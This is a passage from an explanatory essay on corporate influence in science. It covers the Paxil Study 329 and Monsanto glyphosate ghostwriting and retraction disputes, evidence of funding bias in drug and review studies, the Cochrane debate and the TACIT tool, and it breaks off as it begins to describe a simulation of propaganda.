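The journal still did not retract the study. In *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (2026), a letter to the US National Library of Medicine, Murgatroyd lists formal requests for retraction in 2009, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2023. On 8 September 2025 he sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier. The journal published an expression of concern 22 days later that did not specify the concerns. Peter Doshi, an editor at *The BMJ*, called it "devoid of detail". By then other papers had cited the study 451 times.

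Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* reported that a judge has since dismissed the suit. As of late 2026, the paper carries an expression of concern but has not been retracted. A tool that checks only for retractions would therefore not flag it, and the paper record that SciSpace describes has no field for expressions of concern. In his letter, Murgatroyd also asked the library to display the warning prominently on the paper's PubMed record.

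### The glyphosate review and the Monsanto emails

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller developed by Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018. In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of its safety by Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College; Robert Kroes, a toxicologist at Utrecht University; and Ian Munro, a toxicologist at the consulting firm Cantox. They concluded that under present and expected conditions of use, Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans".

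In the acknowledgements, the three thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to exposure assessments and for "many other discussions". They also named Monsanto staff who had provided scientific support, but did not mention any writing by Monsanto.

Fifteen years later, Monsanto expected the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, to classify glyphosate as a possible or probable cause of cancer, and wanted papers in print to counter the classification. *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) reproduces a February 2015 email in which the Monsanto scientist William Heydens discussed the options. One was for Monsanto to ghostwrite some sections and add the names of outside experts. Heydens wrote that this would keep costs down "by us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names",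 and reminded colleagues that they had handled the 2000 paper that way. In March, IARC classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic.

The email became public in 2017, in a lawsuit over non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. Heydens was remarking in passing on events 15 years before he wrote it, so some caution is warranted. But he was among the people thanked in the 2000 paper, and he was writing to a colleague who had also been involved. Older messages are consistent with his remark. In 2001 the Monsanto scientist Katherine Carr asked whether the "team of people" who had worked on the paper could have Roundup polo shirts as thanks, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*.

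There is some evidence on the other side. New York Medical College said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that Williams broke its rule against signing ghostwritten papers, although *Science* described the college's inquiry as a quick review. Bayer maintains that the acknowledgements disclosed Monsanto's role appropriately. U.S. Right to Know, where Gillam worked, is an advocacy group critical of the industry. The public has also seen only part of the millions of pages that Monsanto gave to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

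Monsanto employees probably wrote substantial parts of the paper. The published emails do not establish which parts they wrote or how much the three authors revised.

### Citations after 2017

The emails received wide press coverage, but the paper's use continued much as before. Alexander Kaurov, an astrophysicist who now studies science and society, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced that use in a 2025 article in *Environmental Science & Policy* and summarised the results in the Undark essay *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*. They found that the ghostwritten paper is among the 0.1% most cited academic papers on glyphosate, and that the vast majority of papers citing it do not mention its questionable origins.

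Government bodies also cited the paper, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2024, seven years after the emails came out, Health New Zealand used it to support a statement about glyphosate's low acute toxicity in guidelines for public health officers who investigate drifting farm chemicals. Earlier official uses are easier to excuse. A 2011 Canadian Forest Service publication, for example, cited the paper in answer to a question about cancer.

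Several Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting to articles on glyphosate, but more senior editors removed it. Editors who wanted to keep citing the paper argued that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it, which was true at the time. A literature tool applies much the same test when it checks a paper's publication type and retraction flag. Kaurov told AgFunderNews (*Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*) that AI systems trained on Wikipedia inherit its biases. He and Oreskes also relied heavily on AI to work through the policy documents, papers and Wikipedia edits.

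Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that the paper and another disputed review were only two of about 700 references on mammalian toxicology in its assessment. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, argues that the paper influenced the finding of a 2016 review for New Zealand's environmental regulator because the review cited it. But a reviewer who had already read the underlying studies might have reached the same finding without the paper.

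### The retraction and its grounds

Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the paper on 25 July 2025. They had assumed that others had already done so. Martin van den Berg, a co-editor-in-chief, said it was the first complaint to reach his desk, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). He agreed that the journal could have acted in 2017 and blamed "two parallel information streams not connecting earlier". The investigation took a month, and the retraction notice appeared in late November. Van den Berg gave several grounds:

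- Monsanto employees appeared to have helped write the paper without credit as coauthors, so it was unclear how far the company had shaped the conclusions.
- The authors based their conclusion about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies, and left out other long-term studies that existed at the time.
- Monsanto may have paid the authors without the paper disclosing it.
- The paper had influenced regulators for decades, which made these problems more serious.

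Van den Berg wrote in the notice that the editors had lost confidence in the results and conclusions. He took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Kroes and Munro had died, and Williams did not reply to the journal.

### The inquiry into two more papers

In June 2026 another publisher, Taylor & Francis, confirmed that it was investigating two papers in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, as Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reported. One is a 2015 review of tumours in rodent studies by Helmut Greim and colleagues, and the other is a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Kaurov considers them arguably more important to regulators than the 2000 review. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in urging retraction, has been an expert witness for plaintiffs in glyphosate lawsuits.

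The public evidence on these papers is weaker. Heydens's email names Greim, Kier and Kirkland, but as possible signatories of a future paper. In a separate memo, David Saltmiras of Monsanto reported that he "ghost wrote" the 2015 review. Krimsky and Gillam treat this as hidden involvement, but Saltmiras was one of the review's four named authors, and Bayer points out that the review identified him as a Monsanto employee. If he wrote most of it, its account of who did what may have been wrong, but any reader could see that Monsanto had taken part.

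Kirkland says he and Kier were solely responsible for writing the 2013 paper and that it "was not ghostwritten". One of Greim's coauthors also stands by their review.

### The call to reverse the retraction

In July 2026, 66 researchers asked for the 2000 review to be reinstated. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, call the retraction censorship. The editorial appeared in *EXCLI Journal* after disputes with two other journals. The signatories say that van den Berg would accept only a shortened version, and that the second journal's publisher delayed the editorial after the journal's editors had accepted it.

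The signatories mainly argue that the notice identified no fraud or scientific flaw. Retraction guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, let editors act when they lose confidence in a paper's integrity, a standard the signatories consider too subjective. But leaving out relevant studies can be a scientific flaw in a review, whatever the reason.

The signatories reasonably reply that other companies owned the missing studies, so Monsanto could not have handed them over, and that the 2000 paper disclosed the limitation. This largely answers the suspicion that the authors hid unwelcome results, but the review still depended on one company's unpublished data.

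Borgert and colleagues also argue that later reviewers with access to all the data reached similar conclusions. Their best evidence is the reviews by regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan, and by a joint panel of two United Nations agencies. They also cite Greim's 2015 review, which Taylor & Francis is investigating, and a 2016 review by four expert panels that a consulting firm organised for Monsanto. The panels' declaration of interests stated that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts, but Krimsky and Gillam found emails in which Heydens sent edits. The journal published a correction in 2018. Kaurov, MacLean and Oreskes responded that the editorial "defends a ghostwritten paper by citing additional ghostwritten papers".

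On the ghostwriting, the signatories rely on the medical college's inquiry and on EFSA's statement that its experts understood the authors' links to Monsanto. EFSA pointed out that the acknowledgements disclosed Monsanto's supply of unpublished studies, but that disclosure doesn't show whether Monsanto also wrote the text.

Their complaints about procedure are more persuasive. Van den Berg apparently did not contact the Monsanto scientists named in the paper, who could have described who wrote what, and his fellow editors did not sign the notice. The signatories also object that the notice did not mention the interests of the people who requested it. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which the signatories link to litigation campaigns against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study, and Kaurov declares this funding.

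Of the 66 signatories, 56 declared nothing. The other ten reported ties from the past five years, some of more than one kind: two had worked for organisations with an interest in glyphosate products, five had consulted or received other payment related to those products, and six had taken part in regulatory or legal proceedings on behalf of interested parties. The lead author, Christopher Borgert, is one of those six. His clients have included Monsanto and Bayer, according to Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026). He said that Monsanto had no part in the editorial, but that he hoped Bayer or someone else would cover the fee of more than $6,400 he had paid to make it free to read at the second journal.

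The five-year limit leaves out some relevant history. Three signatories, Colin Berry, Helmut Greim and Keith Solomon, coauthored the 2016 review that the editorial cites in support. Greim also led the 2015 review under investigation, and another signatory, Peter Boogaard, edits the journal that published both. Greim, Solomon and Boogaard are among the 56 with nothing to declare. An assistant that extracted the disclosure statement correctly would miss these connections unless it also compared the names with the reference list.

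An earlier version of the editorial had a very different statement, in which the authors admitted to "myriad potential conflicts of interest", including philosophical, political and religious ones. A reader learns nothing about Monsanto from a declaration that covers every possible influence. In the published version, the authors also disclose that they used AI to help search for articles and to assemble their own summaries into a rough draft.

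### Concealed authorship and false conclusions

Who wrote the glyphosate paper affects how much evidence it provides for its conclusion, but both sides of the dispute sometimes treat its authorship and its conclusion as one question. Suppose independent toxicologists would write a reassuring review 90% of the time if a product were safe and 30% of the time if it were harmful. A reassuring review from them should triple a reader's odds that the product is safe. If a manufacturer would publish a reassuring review 95% of the time in either case, its review should leave the odds unchanged.

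A reader who learns that the manufacturer wrote the review can therefore no longer rely on it as the judgement of three outside experts, but can still check its arguments and data. The manufacturer's authorship does not make the review evidence of harm.

People seem to discount work they know was ghostwritten. Lacasse, Leo and colleagues (2012), in *Knowledge of undisclosed corporate authorship (“ghostwriting”) reduces the perceived credibility*, gave 67 experienced nurses a description of a fictional antidepressant trial and told about half of them that the paper was ghostwritten. Those nurses found it less credible than the others did. The experiment was small and gives little indication of how far a reader ought to discount such a paper.

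Study 329's authors still dispute that it was ghostwritten, but other researchers reanalysed the trial and found the paper's conclusion wrong. The evidence that the glyphosate review was ghostwritten is fairly strong, though experts still disagree about whether its conclusion is right.

Part of that disagreement arises because IARC considers whether a substance can cause cancer at all, whereas regulators consider whether it is likely to do so at the doses people encounter. Neither Shaw's view nor that of Oliver Jones, a chemist at RMIT University in Melbourne, depends on the 2000 paper. Shaw regards glyphosate as a likely human carcinogen but thinks the amounts in food are negligible and the risk to agricultural workers is significantly greater. Jones says that unclear authorship does not make results wrong and that many other reviews support glyphosate's safety.

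### What the paper's record contained

An AI research assistant usually starts from a paper's record, and for 25 years the record of the glyphosate review gave little reason for suspicion.

| Period | What the public could know | Authors in the record | Retraction notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2017 | Monsanto's help, as described in the acknowledgements | Williams, Kroes, Munro | None |
| 2017 to November 2025 | The emails about who did the writing | Williams, Kroes, Munro | None |
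| Since November 2025 | The emails and the journal's reasons for retracting | Williams, Kroes, Munro | Yes, where databases and copies are up to date |

The names belonged to real scientists, two of them at universities, and the record correctly showed no retraction. Checking the author names and retraction status would therefore have revealed no problem, even during the eight years when anyone could read the emails. An assistant with the full text could have found Monsanto in the acknowledgements, but they mentioned only data and discussions. To learn about the ghostwriting, it would have had to search news reports or court files, which a literature search does not normally include.

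A paper's retraction status can also reflect pressure from a company. In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported harm in rats fed Roundup or genetically modified corn. Industry and academic scientists criticised the study heavily. Krimsky and Gillam found that Monsanto had organised a campaign for the study's retraction while trying to hide its role. They also found that the journal's editor had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto in 2012 for $400 an hour. The editor retracted the study in 2013, saying its results were inconclusive but not incorrect. Another journal later republished it.

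The criticisms of the rat study may well have been right, but from 2013 to 2025 a tool that excluded retracted papers would have dropped the original report of that study, which was unfavourable to Roundup, and kept the review that Monsanto had helped to write. Even after the journal retracted the review, AgFunderNews found a copy without a retraction notice on a US National Institutes of Health website through a quick Google search.

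## Comparisons of industry-funded and independent studies

Lawsuits exposed the ghostwriting on hormone therapy and glyphosate, but such cases can't show how often funding affects ordinary research. Researchers estimate this by collecting many studies of similar products, sorting them by who paid, and comparing how often each group reaches a finding that favors the manufacturer.

### Drug and device trials

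The most cited comparison is a Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017). It combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies with other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

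The review reports its results as risk ratios (also called relative risks). Each ratio is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature.

| Feature of the study | Papers pooled | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour it | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
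| Results on harms favour it | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

If half of the independent studies reached favourable conclusions, a risk ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67% of the industry-sponsored ones did. The confidence interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, so if it includes 1, there may be no difference. The estimate for harms is therefore too uncertain to be of much use.

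The figure of 0.83 means that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of independent studies did. A person or tool that reads only the conclusions would miss this.

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues found that sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers unaware of who receives which treatment. They found no difference in how trials generated or concealed the random sequence, in follow-up, or in selective reporting of outcomes. A reviewer using a standard checklist would have rated sponsored and independent studies about equally, or the sponsored ones slightly higher. They concluded that an industry bias exists that standard risk-of-bias assessments cannot explain.

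They rated their evidence as moderate quality for efficacy results and low quality for conclusions, and their search ended in February 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern in later trials. Among the most-cited trials with industry funding, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone (279 of 303) and 80% of those with mixed funding (85 of 106).

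### Reviews of passive smoking and soft drinks

Researchers have found much larger differences among review articles, whose authors have more freedom to decide what the evidence adds up to.

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Most of the reviews did not disclose their funding, so Barnes and Bero also used outside records to identify authors with ties to the tobacco industry. Maira Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues (2013) did a similar study of 17 systematic reviews on sugary drinks and weight gain, using the conflicts of interest that the reviews declared. One review had two conclusions, so the study covered 18 conclusions. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight.

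| Finding | Reviews with ties to the industry | Other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Passive smoking is not harmful | 29 of 31 (94%) | 10 of 75 (13%) |
| Evidence is insufficient to link sugary drinks to weight gain | 5 of 6 (83%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Results favour artificially sweetened drinks | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |

After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds of finding passive smoking harmless were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties (95% confidence interval 16 to 477). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio exaggerates the contrast when the percentages are far apart. The unadjusted risk ratio, 94% divided by 13%, is about 7.

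The soft drink comparisons are based on very few reviews. In the sweetener study, the risk ratio of 17 has a confidence interval from 2 to 127. Review quality does not seem to explain the difference, because three of the four sponsored reviews and 20 of the 23 others had a high risk of bias.

Better products cannot explain these gaps, since the reviewers were mostly summarising other people's studies. But counting conclusions does not show which group was right. For passive smoking, there is good outside evidence, since the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1986 that it causes lung cancer in nonsmokers. The counts also don't show that money changed anyone's mind. Industries may hire people who already agree with them, as the sugar foundation may have done with the Harvard nutritionists.

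### How a well-conducted trial can favour its sponsor

A company that pays for a trial usually chooses the question. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers test whether a new drug is no worse than an existing one, within a margin set in advance. This is easier than showing that the new drug is better. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* looked at trials that directly compared active treatments and found favourable results in 55 of 57 industry-funded trials with a non-inferiority or equivalence design.

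The comparator, the treatment that patients in the other group receive, can matter as much as the drug itself. Statisticians often cite the example of Vioxx, Merck's painkiller. In VIGOR, a large trial funded by Merck, researchers compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. Sterne (2013) recounts in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* that patients taking Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems than those taking naproxen, but five times the risk of a heart attack.

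The trial's investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial showed an increased cardiovascular risk. By then, an estimated 80 million people had taken the drug. Jonathan Sterne, a medical statistician at the University of Bristol, thinks Merck's interests probably influenced the choice of naproxen as the comparator. A patient with arthritis would have wanted to know which of roughly 30 similar drugs offered the best balance of benefit and harm, and a comparison with naproxen alone could not show that.

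Companies can also have practical reasons for choosing a weak comparator. Tafamidis, a drug for a rare heart condition, costs over a quarter of a million dollars a year in the United States. Hilda Bastian reports in PLOS's *There's Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias* that the drug's manufacturers have not supplied it for trials of potential competitors, so some companies test new drugs against a placebo in countries where patients can't get it. Researchers at Germany's health technology agency estimated that buying tafamidis for a medium-sized trial would add €40 million a year to the cost.

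A company can favour its own drug in a trial through the doses it chooses, even if researchers randomise and blind the trial perfectly and report every number accurately. If it compares its new painkiller at full strength with half the usual dose of an old one, the new drug will probably relieve more pain. If it wants to advertise fewer side effects, it can instead give the old drug at twice the usual dose.

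Companies also influence the choice of outcomes. A trial of an antidepressant might measure mood on two scales at four, six and eight weeks, which gives six possible results. Registries ask researchers to name a primary outcome at the start to prevent them from choosing the best result afterwards. In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to compare the first and last registry entries of 27,227 drug trials. Primary outcomes changed after the start in 47.7% of trials with industry funding and 32.9% of the rest.

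Some of those changes will have been legitimate, such as a correction made before anyone had seen the data. The model was also least accurate on modified outcomes, which made up most of the changes. Still, the association with industry funding remained after adjusting for other trial features.

A reader can check some of these choices if the trial's protocol is public. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that a protocol should contain, including the reason for the choice of comparator and the sponsor's authority over design, analysis and reporting. A company that meets all 34 can still choose a convenient comparator, but it has to explain the choice.

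### Antidepressant trials that companies did not publish

Companies applying to sell a drug in the United States submit their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including ones they never publish. Researchers can therefore check journal articles directly against the FDA's files. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues did this for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008).

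The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, and only three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files. The average effect was about a third larger in the journals (0.41 standard deviations) than in the FDA's files (0.31).

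An invented example shows how this distorts a meta-analysis. Suppose a company runs eight trials of equal size, with these effects in standard deviations:

−0.10, 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50

The eight effects add up to 1.60, so the average effect is 1.60 / 8 = 0.20. Suppose the company publishes only the last five. Those add up to 1.65, so a reviewer who pools them gets 1.65 / 5 = 0.33, which makes the drug look 65% more effective than it is.

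As with the unpublished migraine trial, the reviewer has made no mistake, and an AI research assistant that extracted every number correctly would also get 0.33.

A reviewer might discover the problem by checking a trial registry. If the reviewer found three registered trials without results and assumed that they showed no effect on average, the estimate would fall to 1.65 / 8, or about 0.21, which is very close to the true value. That assumption could be wrong in a real case, but the calculation would at least show readers that the published figure may be too high.

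Publication has since improved. In a 2022 update, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and all 15 were published. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published accurately, two were published as if they were positive, and six were not published. The effect size was 0.29 in the published trials and 0.24 in the FDA data, a gap about half as large as for the older drugs.

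These comparisons mostly involve trials by the drugs' makers, so they do not show whether companies withhold unwelcome results more often than universities do. Researchers need to compare trials of the same drugs by different funders to find that out.

### Differences in size, phase and quality

Some differences between industry and independent trials could produce favourable results without any bias. Industry trials are often larger, and larger trials are more likely to detect a real effect. Companies also tend to pay for late-phase trials of drugs that have already done well in earlier tests, whereas a university team may try something more speculative.

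Trial quality is a poor explanation for the gap. *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) found that 697 industry-funded trials were more likely than 835 others to use blinding, include a placebo and post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Good blinding usually makes a drug look less effective because it keeps patients' and doctors' hopes from influencing the results. A placebo group makes it easier to show that a drug works at all, but it doesn't show whether the drug works better than patients' current treatment.

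*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Among industry-sponsored trials, larger ones were more likely to favour the drug under test. After adjustment for size and other factors, the odds of a significant result in favour of that drug were still 20 times as high when its maker funded the trial as when another company did (95% confidence interval 4 to 93). Because companies funded both groups of trials, a general difference between companies and universities can't explain this result.

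*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) provides the best answer to the objection about better drugs. It compares double-blind trials that tested the same combination of psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

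Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved (an extra 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35). A company counted as involved if it paid for the trial, employed an author or appeared in a conflict-of-interest statement. The gap persisted in trials run after the drugs were approved, so the phase of research is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for enrolment, dose, trial length and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness also had little effect on the gap.

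Oostrom then added unpublished trials, and most of the effect disappeared. Sponsors' trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, and this pattern was weaker for drugs without a sponsor in the trial. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other rules and habits changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

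The study also supports part of the objection. Oostrom found that companies do test more effective drugs and choose weaker comparison drugs. A simple count of favourable results by funder, such as the one in the Cochrane review, therefore combines the effects of both choices with those of selective publication. Psychiatry may not be typical of other fields. Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect* also quotes Oostrom saying that the papers lacked reliable information on side effects.

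Other researchers have compared trials within the same meta-analysis, where the treatments and questions are similar. They express the difference as a ratio of odds ratios. Suppose independent trials find that a drug multiplies the odds of a stroke by 0.80. A ratio of 0.90 would mean that commercially funded trials of the same drug find that it multiplies the odds by 0.72 (0.80 × 0.90), so the drug looks more protective.

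*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight such studies covering 2,725 trials. The overall ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which is consistent with no difference. The ratio was 1.06 in the studies that considered only who paid. It was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12%, in those that considered whether the funder could influence the trial. The researchers had planned this split in advance but said the result needs confirmation.

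A larger project, COMFIT, should eventually provide a better estimate. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe a database of 4,936 trials and report a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), based on about a fifth of the data. The funding source is missing for 35% of the trials, which will limit even the final analysis.

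Some studies of single fields find little or no difference between industry-funded and independent trials. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found a ratio of 1.01 for cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of its trials lacked industry funding. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of others had a positive main result. This gap was statistically significant overall, but not among trials with an active comparator (85% and 71%) or those with a placebo or no comparator (89% and 80%). The comparator may explain part of the gap, or the subgroups may have been too small to detect it, since the independent group had only 37 trials.

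There is strong evidence that published industry trials favour their sponsors, but much weaker evidence that they exaggerate a drug's effect after accounting for missing trials and the choice of question and comparator.

### Distrust of industry as a bias

Critics of this research say that the researchers have prejudices of their own. Schachtman Law's *IARC’s Industry Sniffing Bots Are Coming for You*, a polemical post on a lawyer's blog, cites "white-hat bias", Mark Cope and David Allison's 2010 term for distorting information to serve a righteous cause. In one of their examples, other authors cited papers that found no harm less often than papers that found harm. The post also points out that lawyers who sue manufacturers, and the experts they hire, profit from evidence of harm.

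Critics of industry can also have conflicts of interest, as the glyphosate dispute showed, with paid experts on both sides. But such conflicts do not explain the main findings very well. Turner and colleagues compared companies' papers with the FDA's reading of the same trials, and Oostrom compared numerical results for the same drugs. Neither method depends much on the researcher's opinion of the industry. The concern applies more to the soft drink comparisons, because judging whether a review's conclusion is "favourable" leaves more room for prejudice.

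The objection is also a reason for care in applying an average to a single trial. A risk ratio of 1.34 across thousands of trials doesn't show that any particular one is wrong. Readers and language models could discount industry papers too much as well as too little.

In *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, Roig-Loscertales (2026) goes further and argues for abandoning the notion of funding bias, on the grounds that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which industry money introduces systematic error and that treating the money as inherently corrupting stigmatises private research. However, selective publication is one such mechanism, and Turner and colleagues documented it trial by trial. The argument is stronger if "bias" means only a flaw within an individual trial, as it does in Cochrane's tool for appraising trials.

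### Whether funding belongs in a risk-of-bias assessment

A long dispute within Cochrane involves the same difference over the meaning of "bias". In 2013 its library published two opposing editorials on whether the risk-of-bias tool should have an item for funding. Lisa Bero, who had studied the passive smoking reviews and later worked on the Cochrane review of sponsorship, argued that it should, because studies had repeatedly linked funding to results and the existing items did not capture the reason. According to passages reproduced in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh and Hróbjartsson, 2019), supporters of the item point to influences on how researchers conduct a study, code its outcomes and analyse its data, and on what they publish.

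Sterne disagreed. He saw little evidence that industry trials had worse methods or more fraud, and thought the main problems were unpublished studies, selectively reported outcomes and poor comparators. He argued that it makes little sense to mark an accurate trial as biased because its sponsor hid a different one, since the omission causes an error in the meta-analysis, not in the published trial. He wanted reviewers to report conflicts of interest routinely and to treat heavy company funding as a reason to search harder for missing results and scrutinise the comparator.

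The eight invented trials support Sterne on this point. A reviewer who marked all five published trials as high risk would still have a pooled effect of 0.33, with a general warning but no estimate of the error. Searching the registry would have brought the pooled effect close to 0.20. But Sterne's approach only works if reviewers do the search and have somewhere to look. The 12% exaggeration that Nejstgaard and colleagues found in trials open to funder influence, if it holds up, would also suggest that the standard items miss something within the trials.

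Lundh and Hróbjartsson report that only 46 of 151 Cochrane reviews (30%) stated who funded the included trials, and 16 (11%) mentioned the trial authors' conflicts of interest. Reporting was not much better in leading journals, where *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials* found that fewer than half of drug meta-analyses reported the funding of the trials they pooled. Other reviewers went too far and counted funding as a bias in itself. In a sample of 100 reviews, 32 had put it into the risk-of-bias tool, either as an extra item or under "other bias".

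How reviewers treat industry funding can change a review's verdict. Lundh and Hróbjartsson contrast two large reviews of antidepressants. In one, the reviewers found that industry funding made no substantial difference to response or dropout rates, and they rated the certainty of most of the evidence they discussed as moderate. In the other, the reviewers rated every industry trial as having a high risk of bias and the quality of the evidence as very low.

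The finding of no difference seems to conflict with Oostrom's result, particularly since the antidepressant data in both cases come largely from the same trials. The apparent conflict probably has two causes. First, the reviewers included unpublished trials, which also removed most of the effect in Oostrom's analysis. Second, when two companies each run trials that favour their own drug over the other's, the biases partly cancel in a comparison of "industry" with "non-industry" trials. To detect these biases, an analyst has to record which company paid for each trial and which drug it sells.

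### The TACIT tool

Lundh, Hróbjartsson and others have since developed a compromise, the Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT). Reviewers use it alongside a risk-of-bias assessment, and it keeps a cause for concern about a trial separate from a judgement that the result is biased. As Lundh, Boutron and colleagues describe in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, the reviewer works through a series of guidance questions and makes three judgements:

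1. whether there is "notable concern" about the trial's funders;
2. whether there is notable concern about its main academic researchers;
3. whether there is notable concern about the trial overall.

The reviewer also records whether there was enough information to make the judgement, because a paper with no funding statement might otherwise be treated as having no conflict of interest. In one of the studies behind the tool, a structured search beyond the trial's own publications improved the identification of funding and conflicts of interest.

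Reviewers can then use the overall judgement in a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation without the trials that raise notable concern. Suppose that, of the five published trials in the invented example, these are the three with the largest effects (0.35, 0.45 and 0.50). They average 0.43, while the other two average 0.175, so excluding the three would show readers that the pooled effect of 0.33 depends heavily on them. The gap could still have an innocent cause, such as a higher dose, so reviewers would need to look for one.

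If the same company had paid for all five trials, there would be no trials with other funding to compare them with. The judgement would then mainly be a reason to look for missing trials and check the comparator, much as Sterne wanted.

Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* is still new. Reviewers can use an unpublished version with an Excel application and are asked for feedback. A manuscript is planned for early 2026, and Cochrane held a webinar on the tool in February 2026.

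The hardest practical problem for reviewers who use TACIT is probably where to set the threshold for what counts as notable. A company that designs, runs and analyses a trial has far more influence than one that only donates the pills, and a single speaking fee paid to an author is another kind of tie. Bastian points to a 2022 review by Scott Graham and colleagues, who found no study that adequately measured how the amount of sponsorship affects results, and very little research on the effect of its type. Only one small study had tested whether free medication made a difference, and it found no effect. For now, reviewers have little evidence to guide their decision.

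## Models of how selective evidence misleads honest readers

Company documents can't show how much the tobacco industry's campaign changed people's beliefs, because other things influenced those beliefs at the same time. In a simulation, researchers can add or remove a propagandist and leave everything else unchanged.

### Scientists, policymakers and a propagandist

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a simulation to test whether the tobacco industry's methods could mislead people who reason carefully. Its scientists choose between two actions, such as two treatments. Action A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Action B is new and succeeds slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1)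 that B is better.

The simulation then runs in rounds:

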